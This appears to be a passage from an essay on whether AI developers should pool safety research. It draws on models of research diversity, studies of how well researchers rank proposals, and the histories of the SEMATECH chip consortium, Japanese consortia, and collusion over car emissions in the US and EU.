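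There can also be too much variety when firms can block their rivals from particular research paths, according to *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*. Suppose running a team costs 0.2 and the first developer has exclusive rights to A. The second developer would still run B, because it expects 0.225. But B adds only 0.15 to the chance of success, so if a success is worth 1 to society, the team costs more than it contributes. When a safety finding also protects people outside the industry, a success is worth more to society than the prize, and excess variety becomes less likely.

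### Safe and risky projects

Rivals that choose similar projects may still choose risky ones, and economists disagree about whether competition leads firms to take more risk or less. A riskier project here is one whose results vary more around the same average. Dasgupta and Maskin expect rivals to take too much risk in many cases. Suppose one firm's project will score between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely, and its rival can choose a project with the same range or one with a range of 3 to 6. With the wider range, the rival can win even when the first firm scores 5. The rival ignores the first firm's loss in that case, which is larger than the first firm's gain from the wider range when it scores near 4.

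de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, likewise found that a patent race can't be too safe, and may be too risky, if invention times are distributed symmetrically. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, reached the opposite conclusion. A safe project is one on which rivals will probably succeed too, so more of what a firm earns from it comes at their expense. In the example, all of the 0.25 that a second team earns on A would otherwise have gone to the first team, compared with 0.075 of the 0.225 it would earn on B.

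The direction depends on the shape of the possible results, so a pool can't learn from these models whether its members take too many risks or too few. Some safety researchers think the field is too cautious. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding favour unambitious projects, and thanked people whose ambitious work hadn't paid off. One person replied that interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have done instead. A pool whose committee shared that view might have ended most of its members' interpretability work.

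### Developers that disagree

So far both developers have known the true chances. Now suppose the second mistakenly believes they are reversed, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. It chooses B while the first chooses A, and the chance that at least one approach works is 0.65. If they pool their research and a committee funds only its favourite, that chance falls to 0.5 for A or 0.3 for B.

| Developers' views | Working separately | Pool that runs both | Pool that funds one favourite |
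|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| One prefers A, the other B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 or 0.30 |

How a pool decides matters more than whether the developers pool at all. When the developers agree on the best approach, a pool widens the range only if it deliberately funds their second choice. When they disagree, separate work already covers both approaches, so a pool can at best preserve that range.

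A pool could build this into its rules by scoring each proposal on how much it adds to the rest of the programme. With one team already on A, a second A team would score 0 and a B team 0.15, whereas judged on their own they would score 0.5 and 0.3. A simpler rule would let each member nominate one project and require the nominations to use different approaches.

Cost complicates both rules. A pool that cares only about the prize would run B only if a team costs less than 0.15. Funding just the favourite also saves the cost of a team, which matters more to developers short of cash.

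The number of approvals a project needs can also affect how many projects go ahead. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* identifies conditions under which larger hierarchies invest in fewer projects. In its model of hierarchy, which comes from the economists Sah and Stiglitz, a project goes ahead only if every level approves. If each of three levels independently approves a good proposal 80% of the time, only 51% of good proposals get through. A joint project that needed approval from its own director and then each member could easily have three levels.

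Researchers might instead keep control of their work. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) argues that universities are valuable for early-stage research because they commit to letting scientists follow their own interests. Companies allow less of that freedom in exchange for focus. A pool could likewise give grants with few conditions for new approaches and take tighter control once an approach is close to use.

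### Division of labour among scientists

Philosophers of science have asked the same question about whole research communities. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined scientists trying to find the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods. If each chose the method most likely to succeed, they would all choose the same one, although the community would do better if they split between the two. Kitcher argued that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants personal credit may prefer a less promising method with fewer competitors, as the third developer does above.

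How credit is shared affects how widely researchers spread across approaches. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. This custom draws more people to the most promising programme than rewarding every programme that reaches the goal would, and he considered this efficient because making the same discovery again usually adds little.

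Suppose instead that each successful approach in the example earns its own prize of 1. A developer would then choose B, because working on it alone has an expected prize of 0.3, compared with 0.25 from sharing A. The rule that Strevens defended leads to the worse outcome here. His argument relies on extra people raising a programme's chance of success, but a second team on A adds nothing.

These arguments are about rewards, but sharing results can by itself narrow the range of approaches. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method, whose success rate they knew, and a new one, whose rate they didn't. Each began with a random opinion of the new method, used whichever method seemed better, and updated that opinion from their own results and those of the colleagues they were in contact with. The group settled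 faster when everyone saw everyone's results, but it settled on the better method more often when the scientists formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results.

Shared early results can mislead every developer at once. Suppose an established test catches 50% of deceptive answers and a new test catches 55%, though nobody knows this yet. In a trial on ten deceptive answers, there is a 26% chance that the new test catches four or fewer. If every developer sees that trial and abandons the new test, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. A developer that hadn't seen the trial might keep testing it and discover that the new test was better.

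Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. After a 1954 study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers, and the correct explanation took about three decades to return. In the simulations, either limited communication or strong initial opinions could keep both methods in use long enough to test each properly. With limited communication and strong opinions together, the scientists could disagree indefinitely and never settle on the better method, so the variety also needs to end.

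*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how much the result depends on the chosen values. Less communication helped only in a narrow range of hard cases, with few scientists, small experiments and methods of nearly equal quality. Elsewhere, sharing more did no harm or helped, and the paper advised against restricting communication based on these models. The ten-answer trial shows why experiment size matters. With 100 answers, the chance that the new test catches fewer than half falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below one in a thousand.

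There are few frontier developers, which fits one of the conditions, but they can usually run a safety test thousands of times. The danger is greater for questions that allow few trials, such as whether a training method will still work on the next generation of models. Even then, a pool could publish all its results rather than hide any, and promise to fund the new approach for a fixed period, whatever the first trials show.

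### How well researchers can rank safety proposals

A committee that reliably knew which proposals would succeed would need to fund fewer of them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this ability by measuring how often safety researchers agree on which of two proposals is better. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. An AI model inferred questions that might have motivated those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.

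Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes for about 15 proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for an hour and revised their scores.

| Judgements compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
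| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of 92 pairs | 77% |

Guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was clearly higher only for judgements that researchers still felt very confident about afterwards. The final set also includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

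A real committee would have to judge the difficult pairs too, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to its work. But one AI system wrote all the proposals and had already filtered out weak ones, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

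How often researchers agree also differs from how often they are right. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability r, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Researchers who agree 53% of the time would then each be right about 62% of the time, and those who agree 77% of the time would be right about 87% of the time. If the researchers share mistaken beliefs, they could agree often and still be wrong.

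In the example, a committee that funded only one approach and picked the better one 62% of the time would succeed with probability 0.42. If it picked the better one 87% of the time, that probability would rise to 0.47. Even a committee that always picked the better one would reach only 0.5, compared with 0.65 for running both.

Baig and colleagues also looked at why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one had misread the proposal, a mistake that a careful committee could correct. In 23%, they disagreed about a factual question, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. More discussion may not settle such a disagreement, but running the experiment could. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

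AI models can't yet replace researchers in ranking proposals. The models in the August 2026 study matched the researchers' preferences between about 41% and 60% of the time, give or take roughly ten points. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions. A model's estimate of the chance that one proposal was better could shift by up to 25 points when the order of the two changed.

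AI systems do much better at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, and its runs cost roughly one thirtieth as much as the average human run. Each task had a budget of at most 40 hours on a single high-end chip, so the result may not carry over to large safety projects. For small ones, it could soon be cheaper to try two approaches than to have a committee choose between them.

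## Chip-making consortia in the United States and Japan

Chip makers have run some of the best-studied research pools, usually as consortia, in which companies jointly fund research and often carry it out together. US companies formed the most prominent one, SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), in 1987. Its largest members seem to have spent less on research after joining, though not necessarily because they had stopped duplicating each other's work. In Japan, companies that joined many consortia spent more on research and got more patents per research dollar. None of the main studies measured the range of approaches, so the evidence on that comes mostly from SEMATECH's project records and the members that quit.

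### What the members of SEMATECH shared

In 1985, Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of chips, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Fourteen US companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and AT&T, responded by forming SEMATECH. Together they had about 80% of the country's chip-making capacity. They partly copied Japan's VLSI project, which ran from 1975 to 1985 and included all the major Japanese chip makers. The project cost 130 billion yen, of which the government paid 22%, according to Sakakibara in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*.

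SEMATECH had a budget of about $200 million a year. The US Department of Defense, which worried about relying on foreign chips, paid just under half. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $50 million would have paid 2%, and one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. When GAO interviewed ten US chip makers that had not joined, most said they were too small to afford the minimum.

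SEMATECH's members shared research on how to make chips but kept their chip designs to themselves. The consortium bought new manufacturing machines, tested them in its own plant in Austin, Texas, and passed the results on. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months. The by-laws banned SEMATECH from selling chips but let members do as much of their own research as they liked.

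GAO reports that the members often discovered they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems. They also agreed on common ways to test equipment and began to write industry-wide standards, which reduced suppliers' need to customise machines for each buyer.

### The move towards suppliers' equipment

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget inside its own plant. In 1989, an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from US suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that those suppliers wouldn't survive without help, and began paying them to improve their machines. It spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. To fund these projects, it cut its research on manufacturing methods and dropped testing,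 assembling and packaging finished chips. By 1992, it was using only about 60% of its plant's capacity.

Members disagreed about whether they were getting their money's worth. Thirteen of the original 14 answered questions for GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). Six said they were at least breaking even, and another two said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic said their returns were lower than they had expected. Both had been more interested in the original plan to cut costs and raise yields (the share of chips that work). The other three gave no overall answer.

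LSI Logic and Micron, the one company that hadn't replied to GAO, announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH. Harris followed a year later. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three objected to the consortium's new direction, complaining that it was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

A voluntary pool that changes its agenda can easily lose the members that preferred the old one. If those members continue the earlier work alone, the industry keeps both lines of research, but the companies that leave no longer share the cost. Neither GAO nor Irwin and Klenow tracked how the three companies used the dues they saved.

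The remaining members valued SEMATECH enough to keep paying for it. In 1992, Tech Monitor reported that ten of the twelve members would not pay more to make up for planned federal cuts. But Flamm and Wang (2003) report in *SEMATECH Revisited* that members contributed more after the subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before. They consider this the only certain evidence that many members found SEMATECH worth its cost.

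### Members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 US firms from 1970 to 1993 to estimate how SEMATECH affected its members' research budgets. They included only firms whose main business was chips, so the sample had only six of SEMATECH's 14 members.

Before 1988, members spent an average of 10.5% of their sales on research and other firms spent 7.4%. From 1988 on, members averaged 11.4% and other firms 11.3%, so members' share rose much less. Part of this difference could have come from new, research-heavy firms joining the comparison group, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and changes that affected all firms in a given year. After these adjustments, they reported that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales.

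They used 1.4 percentage points as a rough middle figure. In 1991, the members in their data had sales of $20.7 billion and spent 10.6% of that on research, including their dues to SEMATECH. By this estimate, they would have spent 12% without SEMATECH, or about $300 million more. That saving cut research spending across all the firms in the data by 9%.

Irwin and Klenow considered two ways in which SEMATECH might have affected its members' research spending. If it committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to others, their spending should have risen by up to 1% of sales. If it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone, their spending should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing fitted the results better.

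In their model, each dollar of joint research saves each member θ dollars of its own research. They assume 14 members of equal size, each paying 1% of its sales, with the government matching every dollar. The joint budget is then 28% of one member's sales. Each member saves 28θ% of its sales and pays 1% in dues, so

fall in total research spending = (28θ − 1)% of sales.

A fall of 1.4% means that θ is about 0.09, so a dollar of joint research would have replaced only 9 cents of each member's own work. But across 14 companies, that adds up to $1.20. If this is right, the members learned as much as before for less money.

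### Other explanations for the fall

The government's contribution would have reduced members' spending even if no two companies had done the same work. If the members would otherwise have paid for the whole $200 million programme, the subsidy saved them about $100 million a year, or a third of the estimated fall in their spending.

Free-riding could also explain part of it. Members had to pay dues, so they couldn't free-ride on the joint budget, but they could do less research of their own and rely on what their staff in Austin learned from other companies. Free-riding would have left members knowing less than before, while merely ending duplicated work would not. Irwin and Klenow looked for a difference in labour productivity, but it varied too much to show whether SEMATECH had any effect.

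Companies also chose whether to join SEMATECH. The adjustments account for members having always spent more than other firms, but not for the possibility that their spending would have grown more slowly anyway. A rise in members' sales would also lower research as a share of sales, even if research spending stayed the same. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 members how SEMATECH had affected their research spending, but only five answered. Three said that it hadn't changed their total spending, and two said that it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

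Flamm and Wang later re-ran the calculations and found serious mistakes in the published figures. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been 0.01. The comparison group was also a poor match, because 12 of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making chips and another 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors.

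The table gives Flamm and Wang's estimates from the original data, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets.

| Firms compared | Each firm counts equally | Larger firms count for more |
|---|---|---|
| All 71 firms | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Makers of a broad range of chips | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
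| The same, plus firms that only design chips | 0.07 (0.80) | −1.21 (0.52) |

There is no clear fall in members' spending when every firm counts equally, but the fall is close to Irwin and Klenow's figure when larger firms count for more. The largest members therefore probably made most of any saving. Even with this weighting, the uncertainty is large, since two standard errors either side of 1.53 points gives a range from about $100 million to $530 million a year. Flamm and Wang added more firms and five more years of data, but this made the estimates less precise. They still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' spending somewhat.

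Sharing work can also raise spending, so even a precise figure for the fall wouldn't measure duplication. Flamm and Wang give an example in which two companies must do the same preparatory work before starting different projects. Suppose the preparation costs 60, each company's own project costs another 20, and each project would earn 70. Alone, a company would spend 80 to earn 70, so neither starts. If they split the preparation, each spends 50 to earn 70. Their combined research spending rises from 0 to 100, even though they pay for the preparation only once. A shared set of safety tests could likewise make a new line of research cheap enough to try.

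### Returns on individual projects

According to Flamm and Wang, *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) calculated members' rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. Members had never tracked these benefits consistently, so some of their figures were little more than guesses. If a company would not give a figure, the study counted its benefit as zero, which probably made the estimated returns too low. *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) attributed the shortage of such studies partly to a belief among consortium managers and members that the studies would lack rigour.

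A project might have had a high return because it replaced 14 private versions of the same work, or because no company would have done it alone. Link and colleagues didn't estimate how the projects changed members' own research, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Government-sponsored consortia in Japan

Sakakibara counted 237 government-sponsored research consortia in Japan between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 companies taking part. Researchers in Japan seldom left one company for a competitor, so companies learned little from each other by hiring. Consortia gave them another way to exchange knowledge.

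*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) reports that companies that often joined consortia spent more on research and were more productive at it. Each additional consortium a company took part in per year raised its patents per research dollar by 4% to 8%.

Spending may have risen in Japan and fallen at SEMATECH because the companies joined for different reasons. Sakakibara found that companies with similar abilities join mainly to split costs, while companies with different abilities join more to learn from each other. Companies that want to learn tend to spend more, partly because they need to do their own research to use what they learn. SEMATECH's members were mostly similar companies splitting large costs. Frontier developers are also alike, so a pool of their safety teams would probably be more like SEMATECH than the Japanese consortia.

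A second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002), examined about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the kinds of patent closest to each consortium's goals, and Branstetter and Sakakibara counted each member's patents of those kinds before, during and after the project. They also compared members with similar companies outside the consortia, because the government tended to choose companies that were already good at research. In the tests that came closest to a fair comparison, joining a consortium raised a company's patenting by about 5%.

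Some consortia did much better than others. A company produced more patents when its partners already held patents in similar fields, which Branstetter and Sakakibara took as a sign of high potential spillovers. In one of their estimates, a one standard deviation increase in this similarity raised the number of patents by about 14%. A one standard deviation increase in how often members sold competing products lowered it by about 8%, but this effect was no longer clear in stricter tests.

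Consortia that did basic research performed best. On a five-point scale from applied to basic research, a score half a point closer to basic was associated with roughly 30% more patents. Tighter central management made no clear difference. A larger budget also made no clear difference in several of the tests, though the spending data were poor.

Joining a consortium didn't always end duplication. Companies told Branstetter and Sakakibara that when a joint technology looked commercially valuable, they often ran their own parallel programmes so they could bring it to market quickly once the consortium ended. AI developers could also run parallel programmes on safety methods that make their products more useful.

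Many consortia also owned the patents from their joint research, which gave companies a reason to hold back discoveries. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect this is why members' lead in patenting shrank as most consortia were ending and grew again afterwards. A safety pool with similar ownership rules could delay findings that other developers need before releasing a model.

Sakakibara also collected 398 survey responses from senior research managers in Japan. They reported mostly intangible benefits, such as training researchers, and didn't consider consortia critical to their companies' competitive position.

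### Whether the range of approaches narrowed

The outcome measures in these studies give little information about the range of approaches. Irwin and Klenow had one spending figure per company per year. Link and colleagues looked at completed projects, which leaves out anything SEMATECH had turned down. Patent counts are more detailed, but ten patents on one method count the same as ten on different methods.

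Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar companies' patents were in order to describe the consortium members, but did not test whether a consortium made them more alike. Even that test could mislead about whether the range of approaches had narrowed. Suppose one company has 80 patents in field A and 20 in field B, and its partner has the reverse. Their similarity score is 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each later has 50 patents in each field, the score rises to 1, but together they still have 100 patents in each. Testing whether the range had narrowed would require adding up the whole industry's work on each approach, including work outside the consortium.

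GAO reports that SEMATECH cut its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992, and planned to have about 20 in 1993. But it kept funding rival projects in lithography, the step that transfers circuit patterns onto a chip and the area where it spent most. Between 1988 and 1992 it spent $145 million on lithography, mainly with two suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group, which both developed machines that could make chips with lines 0.35 microns wide. A pool can therefore support more than one approach to a problem, at least when its members consider the problem important enough to pay for twice.

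The fall in the number of projects is harder to interpret. SEMATECH may have merged some, and when it dropped packaging, it gave up a whole problem rather than one approach to a problem. Members could also continue the work at their own expense. The effect on the range of approaches depends mostly on which research the members cut in their own laboratories. The range stayed the same if they only stopped running the same equipment tests 14 times, but it narrowed if they also cut unusual projects that only partly overlapped with SEMATECH's. A pool of AI developers could find out what its members cut by recording each member's safety projects before the pool starts and again a year later.

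### What carries over to AI safety research

Joint testing is probably the easiest part of SEMATECH to copy. AI developers could test an outside company's monitoring software once and share the results, as SEMATECH did when it tested a new machine for all its members. The Japanese results support Katz's view that pools work better for basic research, which in AI safety would include interpretability, than for development. Frontier developers know enough about each other's methods to use shared findings, though they are direct competitors.

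The largest difference between the chip consortia and a safety research pool is that chip makers profited directly from the results. Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed that better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million to $300 million, according to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. Intel therefore had a good reason to pay, regardless of any benefit to the rest of the industry. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the pool, so its members would have less reason than chip makers to keep paying once a subsidy ended.

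If SEMATECH's members learned as much as before for $300 million less, they were simply more efficient. But AI developers tend to spend too little on safety to begin with, so a similar saving would do more good if it stayed in safety research. SEMATECH's by-laws set minimum dues but no minimum for members' own research, so a safety pool that copied them would not stop developers from spending the saving elsewhere.

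Chip makers could also measure whether their manufacturing was improving. At US companies, the share of chips that worked rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, according to figures GAO took from VLSI Research, a firm that monitors the industry. Nobody could be sure how much of this was due to SEMATECH, but it is easy to tell whether a chip works. A safety pool has no equally good measure, since a model can pass a shared test and still be unsafe.

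SEMATECH also gave companies a reason to join by offering members early access to new machines. At first, suppliers that developed machines with its help couldn't sell them to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected, and in 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order and receive the machines first. A safety pool could hardly justify keeping an important finding from other developers for a year, given the harm an accident at any of them could do. It would have to attract members another way, perhaps with public money or early access to tests that large customers require.

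## Joint research on car emissions

Joint research on car emissions is a closer match for much of AI safety than joint research on chips. Most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to strangers who breathe the air, whereas chip makers kept much of the benefit of their research. Car makers have pooled research on exhaust in both the United States and Europe, and both times competition authorities accused them of holding the technology back. The American companies settled in 1969 without admitting anything, and the European ones admitted in 2021 to taking part in a cartel. Neither case established how much cleaner cars would have been without the cooperation.

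### The American smog programme

In 1951, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit put petrol vapour, ozone and nitrogen oxides into a clear plastic chamber, shone ultraviolet light on them and made smog. Until then, American car makers had denied that cars contributed to the smog over Los Angeles. Once scientists accepted his explanation, the companies handed the problem to the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members made 99% of the country's cars, trucks and buses.

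Much of the inside information comes from a memorandum that Congressman Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971). He described it as a confidential Justice Department paper recommending criminal charges. It quotes company documents and grand jury testimony at length, but it gives only the prosecutors' side, and no trial tested its claims.

In 1954, the association formed a committee of company engineers to run all the industry's work on exhaust without competition. A Chrysler vice president said the next year that companies could sometimes solve a public problem faster "by sharing knowledge and by helping each other bear the work load".

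Under the companies' cross-licensing agreement, which took effect on 1 July 1955, each company let the others use its patents on pollution controls for free. If one bought a patent for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to pay a share of the price. If one agreed a royalty with an outside inventor, the others could have the same rate. Another clause, which Judge Real quotes in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), required the companies to exchange "all technical data and other information" about the devices. Each company still set its own budget. In the spending model, full sharing with separate budgets tends to lower what each firm spends.

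The committees also made decisions about when companies would announce and adopt new devices. In January 1958, according to the Congressional Record, the association's engineering committee backed "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date" for any device the industry chose. Ford had upset its rivals the year before by publicising a prototype exhaust catalyst. A former American Motors engineer testified that one committee member had treated the publicity as more or less a broken promise.

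### The crankcase valve

The clearest example of alleged delay involves a simple valve. Engineers estimated that about a quarter of a car's pollution escaped from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. In 1959, General Motors found that a valve already used on military vehicles to keep out mud and sand also stopped these fumes.

The 1955 agreement didn't cover crankcase devices, so General Motors could have fitted the valve first and advertised it. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to crankcases in 1960, and all of them fitted the valve to their 1961 models in California. The association put the cost to the buyer at about $10. According to an American Motors document quoted in the Congressional Record, one reason for announcing the plan before tests were complete was that it might slow down California's regulation of exhaust pipes.

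The companies had to decide whether to fit the valve to their 1962 models in the rest of the country. Studebaker-Packard and American Motors were willing. According to a Ford memo, there was no reason why all Ford cars couldn't have it, and Chevrolet's chief engineer wrote that General Motors could supply it if company policy required. In June 1961, the association asked its members for every reason they could find against making the valve standard nationwide. No company did so until the 1963 models.

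General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which the other car makers and the association joined, points out that California didn't require crankcase controls until the 1963 models, two years after the companies had begun fitting them there. The joint programme could therefore be ahead of the law and still be slower than the members that were ready first. A patent manager at the association told the grand jury that a common date "works both ways", because it also pushed some companies to fit a device before they felt ready.

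### What the government alleged and what it proved

The Justice Department sued the association and the four largest car makers on 10 January 1969. The department accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outsiders, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). A grand jury had investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment.

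Fifteen states brought a similar case the next year. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges a delay of the valve outside California and an agreement in late 1962 to hold back an improved version that California planned to make mandatory. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case itself in 1972 and left it to the lower courts, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Washington v. General Motors Corp* (1972) records.

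| Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The companies shared patents and data | Undisputed, and Real saw nothing illegal in the cross-licence itself |
| No company would release a device unless the others agreed | Real stated this as fact in his ruling, but no trial tested it |
| The companies delayed devices that were ready | Real assumed this for the sake of argument |
| The air was dirtier as a result | The states alleged this, but no court decided it |

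Judge Real dismissed the remaining lawsuits because the plaintiffs wanted him to make companies refit old cars, whereas antitrust law exists to protect competition. By then, the plaintiffs had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay. Real still called the results of the joint programme "less than spectacular".

The government's own case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (Tausend, Dwyer and Atkins, 1970) reprints it in full. The decree contained no findings or admissions. It barred the companies from exchanging confidential applied research, agreeing on installation dates, restricting publicity or jointly judging outsiders' patents. It also required them to leave the 1955 agreement and license its patents free of charge to anyone who asked. They could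 still share basic research on how pollution forms, methods of measuring it, and tests of advanced prototypes.

The ban on sharing applied research was due to last ten years. The Justice Department and the companies first tried to relax the decree in 1981, but Judge Curtis (1982) set that attempt aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* because the department had skipped the required public procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then allowed otherwise lawful joint research on devices again, but kept the ban on agreements to delay their use for another five years.

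### The European diesel decision

The second case began with technical meetings between Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. The carmakers were developing systems that inject AdBlue, a urea solution, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. EU law had set minimum standards for these emissions in 2007, and companies were free to do better.

Removing more nitrogen oxides generally takes more AdBlue, so the size of the tank limits how well a car can clean its exhaust between refills. The amount available per kilometre is

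tank size ÷ distance between refills.

For example, a 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 km allows 1 litre per 1,000 km. To use 1.5 litres instead, the company must either fit a 24-litre tank or ask drivers to refill about every 10,700 km. A bigger tank takes up space and a shorter range annoys drivers, so each company had reason to hope its rivals would settle for less cleaning.

According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the companies coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges between June 2009 and October 2014, and exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. DieselNet, a site about diesel engines, reports that the Commission said this had removed the companies' uncertainty about whether rivals would clean exhaust beyond the legal limits, which it called "over-fulfilment".

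The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission* (2021). All the companies acknowledged taking part and agreed to settle. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting technical development, as Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) notes. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission dropped a second charge about particle filters for petrol cars because it lacked evidence.

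The companies' admission establishes that they coordinated, but not that their cars polluted more as a result. The European Commission based its case on conduct that was "by its very nature" capable of restricting competition, so it did not need to measure extra pollution. In PBS's *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion*, Volkswagen says that the companies never carried out what they discussed at the meetings and that the actual tanks were two to three times bigger than those discussed. BMW says the talks had no influence on its products. If Volkswagen is right, the companies did not keep to the agreed sizes, though they could have used larger tanks to allow longer gaps between refills rather than to make the exhaust cleaner.

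### The cooperation that Europe accepted

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. The department explained its view of each, but its letter is not a formal ruling.

| Joint work | Main reason for accepting it |
|---|---|
| Software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company set the doses for its own models |
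| Focusing joint development on liquid systems | Each company could still develop other technologies |
| A standard filler neck for the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could demand more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one product for all these cars |
| Warnings that the tank needs filling | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car by its warning system |
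| Planning a supply network | It was acceptable if companies shared only anonymous, combined data |
| A common position on future laws | It was acceptable if companies didn't use it to coordinate their products |

The second row matters most for the range of approaches. All three groups put their joint effort into one kind of system, and the European Commission accepted this because each could pursue another alone. But a company that is free to try something else may still have no reason to pay for it. A pool of AI developers could therefore comply with competition law and still leave its members all using a single approach.

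### How a common target becomes a ceiling

When a company's rivals and customers share most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust, its own reward comes mainly from being first. It might gain good publicity, licence fees, or a head start when the law later requires cleaner exhaust. The American agreement eliminated the licence fees, the rules on publicity divided the credit among the companies, and the common date removed the head start.

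Suppose two car companies already meet a legal minimum standard for emissions. Cutting emissions further costs a company 4, and a company that does so alone takes 6 in profit from its rival. The table shows what one company gains or loses.

| | Rival cleans more | Rival meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Company cleans more | −4 | +2 |
| Company meets the minimum | −6 | 0 |

Each company is better off by 2 if it cleans more than the legal minimum, whatever its rival does. Without an agreement, both clean more and each loses 4. If they can agree to stop at the minimum, each loses nothing, but neither cleans more than the law requires and the public breathes dirtier air.

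This has the same structure as Askell and colleagues' example of two developers cutting corners, except that here competition makes both companies careful and cooperation makes them careless. Developers that trust each other more are therefore safer only if they trust each other to take care.

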